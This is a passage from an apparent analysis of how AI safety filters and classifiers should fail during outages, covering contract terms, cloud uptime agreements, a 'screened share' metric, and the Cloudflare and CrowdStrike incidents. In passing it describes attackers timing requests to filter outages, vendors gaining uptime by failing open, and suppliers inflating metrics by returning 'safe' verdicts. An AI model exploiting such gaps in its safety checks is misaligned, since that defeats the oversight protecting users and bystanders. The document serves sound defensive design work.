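Calling a component "fail closed" can be accurate but misleading if it checks only one side of the conversation. Kong's add-on, for example, inspects only inputs by default. Even if it blocked every prompt it couldn't check, an innocent-looking prompt could still produce a harmful reply, which the add-on wouldn't inspect. A contract should state the failure mode separately for inputs, outputs and actions, and identify any that the component doesn't check.

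The input and output checks can also fail independently. If the input check fails open and lets a harmful prompt reach the model, a working output check may still block the reply. The user would then receive nothing harmful, but the supplier should still report the input check's failure, because a model that can use tools may have acted on the prompt before the output check ran.

### A definition for a contract

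A contract that promises only that a filter "fails closed" leaves room for dispute over timeouts, file types and unfinished streams. A more precise contract would define a failure as any case in which the component doesn't return a valid verdict on an item it has agreed to check, within the agreed time and before the item takes effect, whatever the cause. An item would be a prompt, a reply, part of a streamed reply or an action. Text shown before its scan finished would count as a failure, but a completed check that missed harmful content would not.

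The contract would then specify what happens after each kind of failure. The table gives possible terms for a bank that has a backup classifier and wants its chatbot to fail closed. A customer that preferred failing open could change the actions and keep the same events, time limits and notices.

| Event | Action | Time limit | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, timeout, exhausted quota or unreadable verdict | Try the backup classifier, then refuse | 5 seconds for the main check, including retries, and 5 for the backup | Error code on each affected request, and an alert within 5 minutes if failures exceed 1% of requests |
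| Configuration error, such as a wrong identifier or missing permission | Refuse | Immediately | Error that identifies the faulty setting, and an immediate alert |
| File type, language or region that the component doesn't support | Refuse, or send to a check named in the contract | Immediately | List of exclusions in the contract, and an error code each time |
| Check lost partway through a streamed reply | Stop the stream and withhold the rest | 5 seconds after the last checked piece | Message to the user that the reply is incomplete, and a record of any unchecked text already shown |

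The figures are only illustrative. Five seconds matches MuleSoft's default timeout but would feel slow in a live chat, and a programming agent could probably wait longer.

The contract should also assign each task to a party. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft can add the error note, but only the bank's software can withhold the reply. If a gateway sits between them, its operator has to pass the note on intact.

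The supplier should also have to give notice before changing how the component fails. AISIX's new default was the more cautious one, but it could still surprise a business that had counted on its chatbot staying up during an outage. An upgrade can also make a product less strict. In earlier versions of AISIX, the fail-open setting had no effect on guardrails that look for keywords or personal data. In newer versions it takes effect, so after upgrading, a customer who had already turned it on will start letting through content that the gateway can't read.

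## What an uptime guarantee counts

Cloud vendors rarely count a missing safety verdict as a failure. In their standard SLAs, most count requests that return an error code. That works for a database, but when a safety filter breaks, the reply can still look normal. Microsoft warns in its guide to SLAs that under a narrow definition of downtime, a service can cause problems for users without breaching the agreement. Whether an unchecked reply counts as a breach depends on the vendor's wording.

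### Which filters have an SLA

Microsoft, AWS and Google each sell a filter for AI products, but none of the SLAs most likely to cover these filters mentions them by name.

Azure AI Content Safety has the clearest coverage. In its SLA for online services, Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% uptime for Azure AI Services, which include Content Safety. Uptime means the share of a customer's requests that don't return an error code. Microsoft excludes previews and free tiers, so a paying customer would be covered for jailbreak detection but not for groundedness detection while that was still in preview. These terms date from December 2025. Microsoft has since released a September 2026 edition of its *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services*, and buyers should check whether the definitions have changed.

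Microsoft's uptime guarantee doesn't cover slow performance that stops short of an outage, unless a service has its own speed target. If the bank's chatbot waits five seconds for a verdict and the filter answers after six, the message goes unchecked but Microsoft counts the request as successful. Microsoft also excludes failed requests that are "continuously repeated" within five minutes of a first error. This probably refers to automatic retries of the same request. If it meant every failed request in that window, a 43-minute outage in the worked example would count as about nine failures instead of 1,000, and official uptime for the month would be 99.999%.

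Whether AWS's uptime guarantee covers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails may depend on how the customer calls the filter. AWS's list of SLAs has an entry for Bedrock but no separate one for Guardrails. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) applies its 99.9% commitment only to "the Amazon Bedrock APIs for models that are available on Amazon Bedrock". A guardrail attached to a Bedrock model call seems to fall within that wording, since the customer is calling a model. But AWS also advertises separate guardrail calls for use with other companies' models, such as OpenAI's and Google's. These calls involve no Bedrock model, so on a literal reading their failures don't count. AWS's general commitment to offer SLAs for all paid, released services is a reason to think they do.

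The way AWS calculates Bedrock's uptime also favours AWS when a customer uses the service for only part of the day. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of requests in each interval that did not result in an error, and averages the results. An interval with no requests counts as fully available. A bank whose chatbot ran for eight hours on each of 22 working days would use 2,112 of the 8,640 intervals in a 30-day month. Bedrock could fail completely in eight of those intervals, or 40 minutes of banking hours, without AWS owing a credit, so the bank is effectively guaranteed only about 99.6% uptime during the hours it uses the service.

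AWS defines an error as a request that returns "a 500 error code". Rejections for exceeding a quota normally return 429, so they don't count as errors. A strict reading would also exclude 503, the standard code for an unavailable service, but AWS may mean every code in the 500s.

Google's Model Armor seems to have no uptime guarantee that a customer could use. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's list of SLAs didn't include it. Customers manage some of its settings in Security Command Center, Google's security management product, which does have an SLA. Google Cloud's *Service Level Agreement* for that product promises 99.9% uptime, but downtime begins only when every valid request to the Security Command Center API returns a 500 error for at least five minutes. Model Armor has its own API, according to Google Cloud's *Securing your AI advantage*, so it could be down for a day without causing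 any downtime under this SLA, as long as the Security Command Center API was working. The SLA also excludes features that haven't reached general availability and errors that result from quotas.

### Unchecked replies that count as successes

A vendor that supplies a model and a filter together, but guarantees uptime only for the combined request, can improve its measured uptime by failing open, which means letting requests through unfiltered when the filter is down.

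Azure OpenAI is the clearest case, because Microsoft documents that it returns unfiltered replies with status 200. Microsoft's terms for Azure AI Foundry Models, which appear to cover Azure OpenAI, again count requests that return an error code. The terms define an error code as any sign of a failed operation, such as a status code in the 500s. A customer could argue that the `content_filter_error` note in an unfiltered reply is also such a sign. But the terms list status codes in the 200s as an example of success, and the requested operation, generating a reply, did succeed. The natural reading is that an unfiltered reply counts towards uptime. If Microsoft failed closed and returned a 500 error instead, the same filter outage would count against uptime.

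Google's terms for Gemini models lead to a similar result. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises 99.5% uptime and counts only errors in the 500s as failures. When Google skips Model Armor during an outage, the model still answers, so the call presumably returns status 200 and counts as a success. Google also disregards errors unless they affect more than 5% of valid requests for at least five minutes, so official uptime would be 100% even if 4% of calls failed all month.

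AWS counts errors in much the same way. Whether it gains from failing open depends on what Bedrock does with a model call when the attached guardrail is down, and AWS's guidance is unclear on this.

A filter sold separately doesn't create this incentive. If Content Safety returns errors to the bank's software, they count against Microsoft whether the bank chooses to block the message or let it through.

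A vendor could also fail closed without lowering its uptime, by returning a refusal with status 200. Customers would soon notice a chatbot that refused everything, but its uptime under the SLA would still be 100% for the month.

Speed targets can add to the pressure. For customers who reserve capacity, Google Cloud promises that certain Gemini models will stream text faster than a set rate (60 tokens per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro) in 99% of five-minute intervals. Google measures from the first visible token to the last, so an input check that finishes before the reply begins doesn't affect the figure. An output check that holds back batches of text could lower it, so a vendor could meet the target more easily by skipping a slow output check. Google counts only replies with status 200 and more than 75 tokens, which excludes failed calls and brief refusals. Microsoft has a comparable target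 for reserved capacity and gives a 10% credit if it meets the target in fewer than 99% of minutes.

### Combined availability

Suppose the model and the filter in the worked example each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the chatbot fails closed, a customer gets a reply only when both are working, which happens 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%, of the time. About 2,000 of the month's 1,000,000 requests get no answer, twice as many as with the model alone. If the chatbot fails open, its availability stays at 99.9%, but about 1,000 requests go unchecked, of which about one is harmful.

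If a vendor supplies both parts and promises 99.9% uptime, failing closed with a 500 error takes it below its target, and it owes a 10% credit to every customer who claims one. If it fails open, it stays on target and owes nothing. To fail closed and still keep the promise, the vendor would need to run each part at about 99.95%. Google has less reason to worry because its 99.5% promise for Gemini allows 216 minutes of downtime a month, and two parts that were each down for 43 minutes would use at most 86 of them.

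When a chatbot fails closed, each extra check reduces the share of requests it answers. If the model and its separate input and output checks were each available 99.9% of the time, the chatbot would answer 99.7% of requests. These figures assume that the components fail independently. If the model and its checks ran on the same servers and always failed together, failing closed would block no additional requests, because the model couldn't have replied anyway.

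Outages let through about one unchecked harmful request a month, while the working filter misses about 100. Raising the filter's availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would stop less than one more harmful request a month, while cutting its miss rate from 10% to 9% would stop about ten more. On these numbers, the bank should bargain harder over accuracy than over extra uptime, provided that outages stay as short as the SLA promises and attackers don't learn when the filter is down.

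### Web firewalls already count missed checks

Web application firewalls, which companies have bought for years, offer similar protection by inspecting requests to a website and blocking those that look like attacks. In the SLA for its firewall, AWS WAF, AWS (2022) promises 99.95% uptime and counts any request that the firewall "failed to inspect" as an error. The evidence comes from the access logs of the services that pass requests to the firewall, such as AWS's load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. These services can still log the failure when the firewall has crashed and can't log it itself.

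This definition gives AWS no reason to prefer one failure mode over the other. During a firewall outage of nearly two hours in its Irish region, AWS told affected customers that they could switch their load balancers from failing closed, the default, to failing open, according to a copy of its updates in IsDown's *Elevated WAF error rates*. A customer who switched would have had a working but unprotected website, and one who didn't would have turned visitors away. Either way, the requests counted as errors because the firewall had failed to inspect them.

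Google Cloud uses a similar definition for Cloud Armor, its web firewall, and promises 99.99% uptime for policies that apply worldwide. Downtime begins when the share of valid requests that Cloud Armor fails to evaluate stays above 0.01% for at least a minute. Google's threshold for Gemini errors is 500 times as high. Google counts only requests that the firewall could normally evaluate, so an equivalent promise for an AI filter would need to list the languages and file types the filter supports.

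| Service | Promised uptime | What counts against it | A request that went through unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock models | 99.9% | Requests that return a 500 error | Success |
| Azure AI Foundry Models | 99.9% | Requests that return an error code | Probably a success |
| Gemini models on Google's Agent Platform | 99.5% | Errors in the 500s above 5% of requests for five minutes | Success |
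| Azure AI Services, including Content Safety | 99.9% | Requests to the filter that return an error code | Failure if the filter returned an error, but not if it was only slow |
| AWS WAF | 99.95% | Requests the firewall failed to inspect | Failure |
| Google Cloud Armor, worldwide policies | 99.99% | Unevaluated requests above 0.01% for a minute | Failure once above that threshold |

The firewall SLAs show that two of the largest cloud companies will guarantee that a check happens. They may be less willing to promise 99.99% for an AI filter, since running a language model on every message takes far more computing than checking a web request against a set of rules. That is a reason to promise a lower percentage, but it doesn't justify counting something other than whether the check happens.

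### The screened share

The equivalent indicator for an AI product is the *screened share*:

*Screened share = items that received a valid verdict before taking effect ÷ items due for a check*

Every item the contract covers is due for a check, even if it never reaches the filter. Inputs, outputs and actions should each have their own uptime figure, because a perfect record on inputs could otherwise hide a broken check on outputs.

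If a check fails and the product refuses the request, the item still counts as unscreened, even though it did no harm. As with the firewalls, the supplier then gets the same score for the same outage whether the customer has set the product to fail open or closed. In the worked example, 1,000 failed checks give a screened share of 99.9% in both cases. The bank can separately report how many items took effect unchecked, which would be about 1,000 if the chatbot failed open and none if it failed closed.

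A supplier usually can't calculate the screened share from its own records, which cover only the requests that reach it. Suppose the gateway in front of the bank's chatbot logs 1,000,000 prompts, but an old configuration on one server sends 2,000 of them straight to the model. The filter receives the other 998,000 and returns 997,500 verdicts, 500 of them after the chatbot's time limit. The supplier divides verdicts by requests received and reports 99.95%. The screened share is 99.7%, because only 997,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts received a verdict in time.

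The contract then has to divide the 3,000 failures between the bank and the supplier. The bank is responsible for the 2,000 prompts it never sent. The supplier is responsible for the 500 missing verdicts and, if the bank waited as long as it agreed to, for the 500 late ones. The supplier achieved 99.9% on the requests it received.

Who holds the necessary logs depends on how the product is built:

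- On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs both the model and the filter, so it can count its own filter errors. The bank can compare that count with the error notes it has saved.
- On Google's Agent Platform, the customer can count verdicts from Model Armor's optional logs.
- With a separately called filter, the bank's software or gateway has the full list of items and the supplier has the verdicts. To match them, both sides need to record the same request number.

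These logs don't need to contain the customer's message, which matters to a bank whose customers type in account details. A request number, two timestamps, the verdict and the filter's version would be enough. The bank could also send a known harmful test message every few minutes and confirm that the filter blocks it. This would reveal whether someone had accidentally disconnected the filter, even if every log looked normal.

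Suppliers could inflate the screened share by returning "safe" whenever the classifier ran out of time. A contract should therefore count only verdicts from completed checks, and list verdicts from a simpler backup separately. Even then, the screened share does not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

### Outages of OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's status page gives some idea of how often a widely used moderation service has trouble. The longest incident in the table below began at 2 a.m. Pacific time on 1 November 2025 and ended at 1:20 p.m. the next day, a little over 36 hours later. OpenAI classed it as a partial outage and said customers "may have experienced elevated error rate" (*Elevated errors for Moderation API*, 2025).

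Two shorter incidents occurred earlier that year. OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) covers one in April that also affected image generation. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest* (2025) covers one in June that affected a single moderation model.

Pingoru, a website that copies companies' status updates, lists at least four more incidents in 2026. Its *API Error Rates* (2026) describes errors across most of OpenAI's API in March. *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), also from Pingoru, describes errors and delays in April that affected only the Moderation API and lasted until OpenAI added capacity. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* lists two incidents in September that affected many services, including moderation.

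| Date | Approximate length | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | 48 minutes | Moderation and image generation |
| 6 June 2025 | 90 minutes | One moderation model |
| 1–2 November 2025 | 36 hours | Moderation |
| 5 March 2026 | 25 minutes | Most of the API |
| 23 April 2026 | 73 minutes | Moderation |
| 17 September 2026 | 90 minutes | Most of the API |
| 29 September 2026 | Not stated | ChatGPT, the Codex programming agent and most of the API |

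Some of these lengths run from OpenAI's first notice to its last, so the errors may have started earlier. The table may also be missing incidents.

In the three incidents that affected most of the API, OpenAI's language models and its filter had trouble at the same time, so some of the replies that would have gone unchecked were never produced. The other four incidents affected only moderation, or moderation and image generation, so a chatbot that used OpenAI's filter and failed open could have kept answering throughout them.

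OpenAI didn't publish an error rate for the November incident, so readers can't tell how serious it was. The incident lasted 5% of the month. If every request had failed during that time, the Moderation API's uptime for November would have been just under 95%. If 1% had failed, uptime would have been 99.95%, which meets a 99.9% guarantee. An error rate of about 2% would have been enough to break that guarantee.

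OpenAI also didn't say what caused the errors or which customers they affected. It warns that the availability figures on its status page combine all tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may have been better or worse. The most important number for safety is how many messages took effect without a check. OpenAI couldn't have supplied that number, because it depends on what each customer's software did after receiving an error.

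Status pages are also of limited use during an outage. OpenAI posted its first notice about the June 2025 errors 53 minutes after they had ended. A bank that relied on the page to decide when to switch to a backup filter would have switched too late.

Totals from outage trackers can also be too low. Pingoru counts 90 OpenAI API outages between 27 January and early October 2026, with 39 hours and 21 minutes of downtime. Five October incidents account for all but 28 minutes of that, and Pingoru gives no duration for any of the September incidents it lists, so the real total must be considerably higher.

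### What a service credit is worth

Suppose the bank pays $400 a month for a separate filter, and the filter's uptime for the month is 99.5%. Microsoft, AWS and Google would all give a 10% credit at that level under their 99.9% SLAs, so the bank would get $40 off a future bill.

The filter has failed on 5,000 requests, about five of them harmful. If the chatbot failed open and one of the five led to a complaint, a 40-hour investigation at $80 an hour would cost $3,200, or 80 times the credit. If it failed closed and a tenth of the customers who got no reply phoned the bank, at $6 a call, the bank would spend $3,000. These costs are invented. A reply that contributed to a serious injury or a large fraud could cost far more.

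Vendors' credits differ more after a longer outage. If the filter failed completely for as long as OpenAI's November incident lasted, uptime would fall just below 95%. AWS would credit the full $400 under its Bedrock schedule. Google would credit $200 under its schedule for Security Command Center, because it limits credits to half the monthly bill. Microsoft would credit at most $100 under its schedule for Azure AI Services.

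The bank might get a larger credit if the filter and the model were on the same bill. AWS bases its credit on the customer's total Bedrock spending in the affected region that month. With $6,000 of model charges added to the filter charges, a 10% credit would be worth $640. But if a bundled filter fails open and the replies return status 200, the bank has no errors to claim for and gets no credit.

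Credits matter more to the vendor. If 5,000 customers each spent $6,000 a month on a bundled model and all claimed 10%, the vendor would owe $3 million. That is enough to influence how engineers handle a filter outage, and under most of the definitions above it would push them towards failing open. But many customers probably never claim, because an engineer could easily spend more than $40 worth of time on the paperwork. AWS requires the availability figure for every affected five-minute interval and the customer's own error logs. Google allows 30 days to claim, and Microsoft allows 60 for Azure services.

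All three vendors also make credits the sole remedy. Unless the customer's main agreement provides otherwise, AWS applies this limit to "any unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide Bedrock. Microsoft applies it to any performance or availability issue, and its exclusion of other losses also covers those of end users. A court might have to decide whether a filter's wrong verdict is a performance issue under Microsoft's terms. If it is, the bank could claim only credits, which wrong verdicts can never trigger.

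## Choosing how a safety component should fail

A service credit covers little of the cost of an outage, so a business has to decide for itself whether to let some harmful requests through or turn away harmless customers during one. A short calculation can show which option is cheaper, and when a degraded mode would cost less than either.

### A decision rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

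- *p* is the base rate during the outage.
- *r* is the share of harmful requests that a working component would catch.
- *h* is the average cost of a harmful request that gets through.
- *b* is the average cost of refusing a harmless request.

For each request that arrives during an outage, failing open adds an expected cost of p × r × h, and failing closed adds (1 − p) × b. Failing closed is therefore better when:

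*p × r × h > (1 − p) × b*

Failing closed also stops the harmful requests that a working component would have missed. The rule excludes that benefit because their senders can try again after the outage and get through. If they would give up instead, *r* drops out of the formula.

In the worked example, p is 0.001 and r is 0.9, so failing closed is better only if h is more than about 1,110 times b. The bank's invented costs are close to that threshold. If a tenth of refused customers phone the bank at $6 a call, each refusal costs an average of 60 cents. If one in five harmful requests leads to a $3,200 investigation, each harmful request costs an average of $640. That is 1,067 times as much as a refusal, so failing open is slightly cheaper for the bank. If each harmful request also did an average of $30 of damage to someone else, failing closed would be better once that damage was counted.

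The answer is even more sensitive to the base rate. If harmful users gathered during the outage and p rose to 0.05, h would only need to exceed about 21 times b. If each refusal costs 60 cents, an average harm of $13 would justify failing closed.

The length of the outage doesn't appear in the rule because an outage that lasts twice as long doubles both sides. In practice, b and p can both rise as an outage continues. A customer who barely minds a ten-minute wait may miss a payment deadline after a day, which raises b. More people may also learn that the filter is down, which raises p.

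### Where the rule can mislead

Average cost doesn't distinguish reparable harm from irreparable harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000. Most people would take more care to avoid the first, especially if the loss were measured in lives. A company may take less care, because it can't lose more than it owns and its creditors or victims bear the rest.

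A business that fills in the formula from its own accounts will include complaints, lost sales and legal fees, but probably not the losses of outsiders, such as a stranger defrauded with the chatbot's help. Its estimate of h will then be too low, and it will choose to fail open too often. This is a reason for someone other than the business to set the failure mode when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

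Refusals can also endanger people, for example when a nurse asks about a drug interaction and gets an error message. Refused users may also turn to something less safe. After Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had an outage in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected businesses, including whether staff had moved their work to personal devices or unapproved online services. An employee whose company chatbot refuses everything might similarly paste work documents into a chatbot with no filter. For both the nurse and the employee, b is much higher than the price of a phone call.

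Finally, the rule assumes that outages are accidental. If someone who would benefit from a missing check can cause the outage, or learn of it early, then p depends on the failure mode. Failing open gives such a person unfiltered access, so the base rate could be far higher than usual. Failing closed removes that incentive but gives anyone who wants to shut the product down a reason to cause an outage. A business that expects either kind of attack should use a pessimistic p.

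### When a backup beats both

A simple backup filter may let the bank avoid both extremes. Suppose the backup catches 60% of harmful requests, all of which the main filter would also have caught, and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If 5,000 requests arrive while the main filter is down, the extra cost would be about $2,900 if the chatbot failed open, $3,000 if it failed closed and $1,100 with the backup.

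At the ordinary base rate, this backup is the cheapest option whenever h is between about 83 and 3,160 times b. The range is wide enough that a business that can only guess at its costs has a good chance of falling inside it. The savings must also cover the cost of building and testing the backup, and they may not for a small chatbot that loses its filter for 43 minutes a month.

### Five cases

The table applies the rule to four products, with r at 0.9 throughout. All the figures are invented, so a real business would have to replace them with its own.

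| Product | p | h | b | h ÷ b | Fail closed if h ÷ b is above | Cheaper mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot | 0.1% | $100 | $0.50 | 200 | 1,110 | Open |
| Agent about to delete data | 1% | $20,000 | $10 | 2,000 | 110 | Closed |
| Model able to help with biological weapons | 0.001% | $10 million | $5 | 2 million | 111,110 | Closed |
| Hospital transcription tool | 1% | $500 | $50 | 10 | 110 | Open |

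Most harmful replies from a shop's chatbot would embarrass the shop or promise a refund that it doesn't give. If the safety filter goes down, it is reasonable to fail open, leaving the chatbot running unfiltered, until more than about one request in 180 is harmful. The shop can't measure that share without the filter, but a sudden rush of messages from new visitors would be a warning. The shop could keep the full chatbot running for logged-in customers who have ordered before, and offer everyone else a menu of answers about deliveries and returns that are written in advance and so don't need a filter.

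**An agent about to delete data.** Under the rule, the agent should clearly fail closed for deletions. But it also makes edits that a user can reverse in a minute, and stopping those costs more than it saves. Its failure mode should therefore depend on whether someone can undo the action. Engineers can also make more actions reversible. If the agent moves files to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them, a wrong deletion might cost $50 to put right. That is five times the cost of a delay, far below the break-even ratio of 110, so the agent can keep working during an outage. Payments and emails have no such holding area, so the agent should hold them until a person can review them.

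Claude Code has some of the parts of such a system. Users can write fixed rules that forbid certain actions or require approval for them, and these rules take effect before the classifier checks the action. A ban on accessing a customer database should therefore still hold if the classifier is down. According to Anthropic, if it has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers, a session that would have used auto mode starts in manual mode and asks the user for approval. Asking for approval works best if few actions need it, so that people don't start approving them out of habit.

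**A model able to help with biological weapons.** The $10 million figure assumes that one harmful answer in 100,000 leads to an attack that costs $1 trillion. Nobody can measure these numbers, but the ratio in the table is 18 times the break-even point, so failing closed would still be better if the estimate were ten times too high. However, nearly everyone the model refused would be asking about something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet.

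A weaker model could serve those users during the outage. Anthropic has used this kind of fallback for a different risk. After critics objected that its Fable 5 model was downgrading some requests about developing advanced AI without telling users, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older model. That fallback relies on a working classifier to pick out the requests to downgrade. If the biology classifier were down, the provider couldn't tell which requests were about biology, so it would have to send every request to the weaker model. It would need enough spare computing capacity, and a fallback model it considered safe to run without the classifier.

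A hospital transcription tool turns a recorded consultation into a written note, and its safety component looks for statements that nobody made, such as an invented drug dose. If the component fails closed, the doctor has to write the note from memory, which can introduce other errors. If it fails open, an invented dose may reach the pharmacy. The tool could instead fail open for the doctor and closed for the medical record. The doctor would get a draft marked as unchecked, the hospital would keep the recording, and nothing would enter the record until the component recovered or the doctor compared the draft with the recording.

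The rule assumes that refusing a harmful request prevents the harm, but a self-harm detector that offers help doesn't block anything. When it detects that a user may be at risk, it adds a helpline number to the reply. Failing open would send the reply without the helpline number, while failing closed would give a person in distress an error message, which is probably the worst response available.

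The better degraded mode is to show the helpline to everyone until the detector recovers. With p and r as in the worked example, this is worthwhile if offering help to one person at risk is worth more than 1,110 times the annoyance of seeing an unneeded phone number. Few people would dispute that for a short outage. Over several weeks, users might learn to ignore the message, so the detector still needs to be repaired.

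### Cloudflare's outages

Security companies have already had to make these choices at a much larger scale. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Cloudflare's bot-management module works much like an AI safety component. A machine-learning model scores every request for signs that it came from a program, and each website can block requests based on their scores.

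Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to this module. Engineers had changed a database's permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of the model's configuration file. The file now exceeded the module's limit of 200 features, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes and at first produced a bad one only some of the time, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

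The bad file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors got errors instead of the websites behind it. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away many real people. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. If zero meant "harmless" in an AI filter, the same fault would let everything through without an error. Such a filter therefore needs a "no verdict" value distinct from any score.

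Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare security check that was down. Cloudflare's security systems also kept its own staff from some of the tools they needed, according to the company's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025). A bank that wants to be able to change its filter's failure mode during an outage should make sure the switch works when the filter is down.

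A second outage on 5 December affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. While strengthening the firewall against a newly disclosed vulnerability, engineers turned off an internal testing tool and triggered an old bug. TechInformed reported that the sites that went down that morning included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai.

In both outages, a fault in a security feature stopped traffic that the feature was only supposed to inspect. Cloudflare (2025) concluded that it had "incorrectly applied" hard failures, and promised that critical parts of its network would return to a known good state or let traffic pass without a score if they received a bad configuration file. It also expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services.

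The redesign Cloudflare finished in 2026 set an order of preference for how components fail. A component that receives an unreadable update keeps using its last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it can't, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot management now fails open in that case. Cloudflare also releases configuration changes gradually, so that a bad one should reach only a small share of traffic before the system reverses it.

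Failing stale would suit many AI filters, because last week's classifier still recognises most of what this week's does. It would help after a bad update but not after a server outage or an exhausted quota. New failure handling can also cause failures. In February 2026, a change made under the same resilience programme, intended to replace a risky manual process, caused another Cloudflare outage.

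Cloudflare's decision to let bot management fail open fits the decision rule. For most websites, a few hours of extra bots do little harm compared with losing every visitor. Failing open doesn't suit every security check, though. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service for companies' internal applications failed closed, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. An intruder there could do far more damage than a bot on a public web page, so failing closed was easier to justify.

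### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were not back online until 29 July. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

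The update required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of data, but Falcon's code supplied only 20, so Falcon crashed the computer when it tried to read the missing item. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests hadn't revealed the problem because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never needed to read it.

Nobody had chosen this failure mode. Much of Falcon ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine instead of one program. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* criticised this design and pointed out that Linux offers a way for security software to get the information it needs without running in the kernel. An AI product can likewise run its classifier separately from the rest of its software. If the classifier crashes, the product won't receive a verdict,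 but it can still apply the failure mode its owner has chosen.

CrowdStrike responded mainly by making bad updates rarer and easier to recover from. It now releases updates in stages, and Falcon detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the computer into a safe mode. Customers can delay updates on their most important machines or lock them to a particular version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). However, CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a computer with paused updates stays protected but becomes less effective at detecting new attacks over time. A business that locked its AI filter to an old version would face the same trade-off.

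The outage also shows how much disruption a protective component can cause by stopping the systems it protects. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet-connected systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The researchers could see whether a system responded, but not whether any patient was harmed or whether staff found a workaround.

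Hospitals also have a lot to lose from running without protection. When a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to use its emergency procedures, they last more than 24 days on average and cost $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike incident. Most of the disrupted services that Tully and colleagues timed recovered within six hours. An attack therefore causes about 100 times as much downtime as a six-hour outage. If downtime were the only concern, a hospital whose security software had failed should shut its computers down for six hours only if the chance of a successful attack in that time were above about 1%. Taking stolen patient records into account would lower that threshold, and taking into account patients who needed urgent care during the shutdown would raise it.

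### Who should set the default

The main argument for making every safety component fail closed is that people notice the failure. If a chatbot stops answering, customers complain and engineers repair it, but a chatbot that answers without its filter can seem to work normally for weeks. Failing closed also means that the harm from an outage falls on the companies that can fix it, while failing open shifts some of that harm to people who have no contract with anyone involved.

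But a business whose filter keeps taking its chatbot offline may remove the filter. In the worked example, the filter catches 900 harmful requests a month. With 99.9% availability, failing closed during outages stops about one more. If one in 1,000 similar businesses removed the filter, the added harm would cancel out the benefit from all the others. If the base rate rose to 5% during outages, failing closed would stop about 45 more requests for each business, and about one business in 20 would have to remove the filter to cancel that out. A universal rule to fail closed would also be wrong for the self-harm detector, and it would have required Cloudflare to keep blocking websites whenever its bot scores failed.

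The alternative is to let the deploying business choose. It knows far more than the vendor about its users and the consequences of refusing them. The vendor of a general-purpose filter may not know whether a customer runs a shoe shop or a crisis line. The business can also build degraded modes that a vendor can't, such as a menu of prewritten answers or a marked draft for a doctor.

This argument assumes that the business makes a choice. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that people make trade-offs between security and reliability even when they aren't aware of them. A developer who has never read about a filter's failure mode has accepted whatever the vendor picked. And a business that does choose has little reason to consider harm to strangers, so its choice is least trustworthy when the potential harm is greatest.

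Choosing the default is therefore a separate question from deciding who may change it. Failing closed is the better default for a component that blocks things, because a business that hasn't considered how the component should fail will then learn of the problem through an outage rather than through harm to someone. The business should be free to change that default when the harm would be limited, reversible and mostly confined to itself or its customers. That would cover the shop and many of the programming agent's actions. For the model that could help with biological weapons, the model provider should set the failure mode and not let individual customers loosen it, since one customer's choice could put everyone else at risk. Components that offer help should default to offering it.

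A vendor could prevent many surprises by asking businesses during set-up how the component should fail, and by supplying a basic degraded mode so that users get more than an error page when it fails closed. Some businesses would click through the question without reading it, but they would be no worse off than with a hidden default.

Emergency changes need an expiry date. One question from Krebs on Security was whether companies had a plan to undo the changes they had made during Cloudflare's outage. If a bank switches its chatbot to fail open during an outage, the setting should revert automatically after a day or so unless someone renews it. Otherwise the chatbot will send customers unfiltered replies during the next outage, perhaps months later, when nobody remembers the change.

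## What accuracy can be promised

A bank that has chosen how its chatbot should fail still doesn't know how often the filter is wrong while running. Uptime SLAs don't compensate the bank for the 100 harmful requests a month that the filter in the worked example misses.

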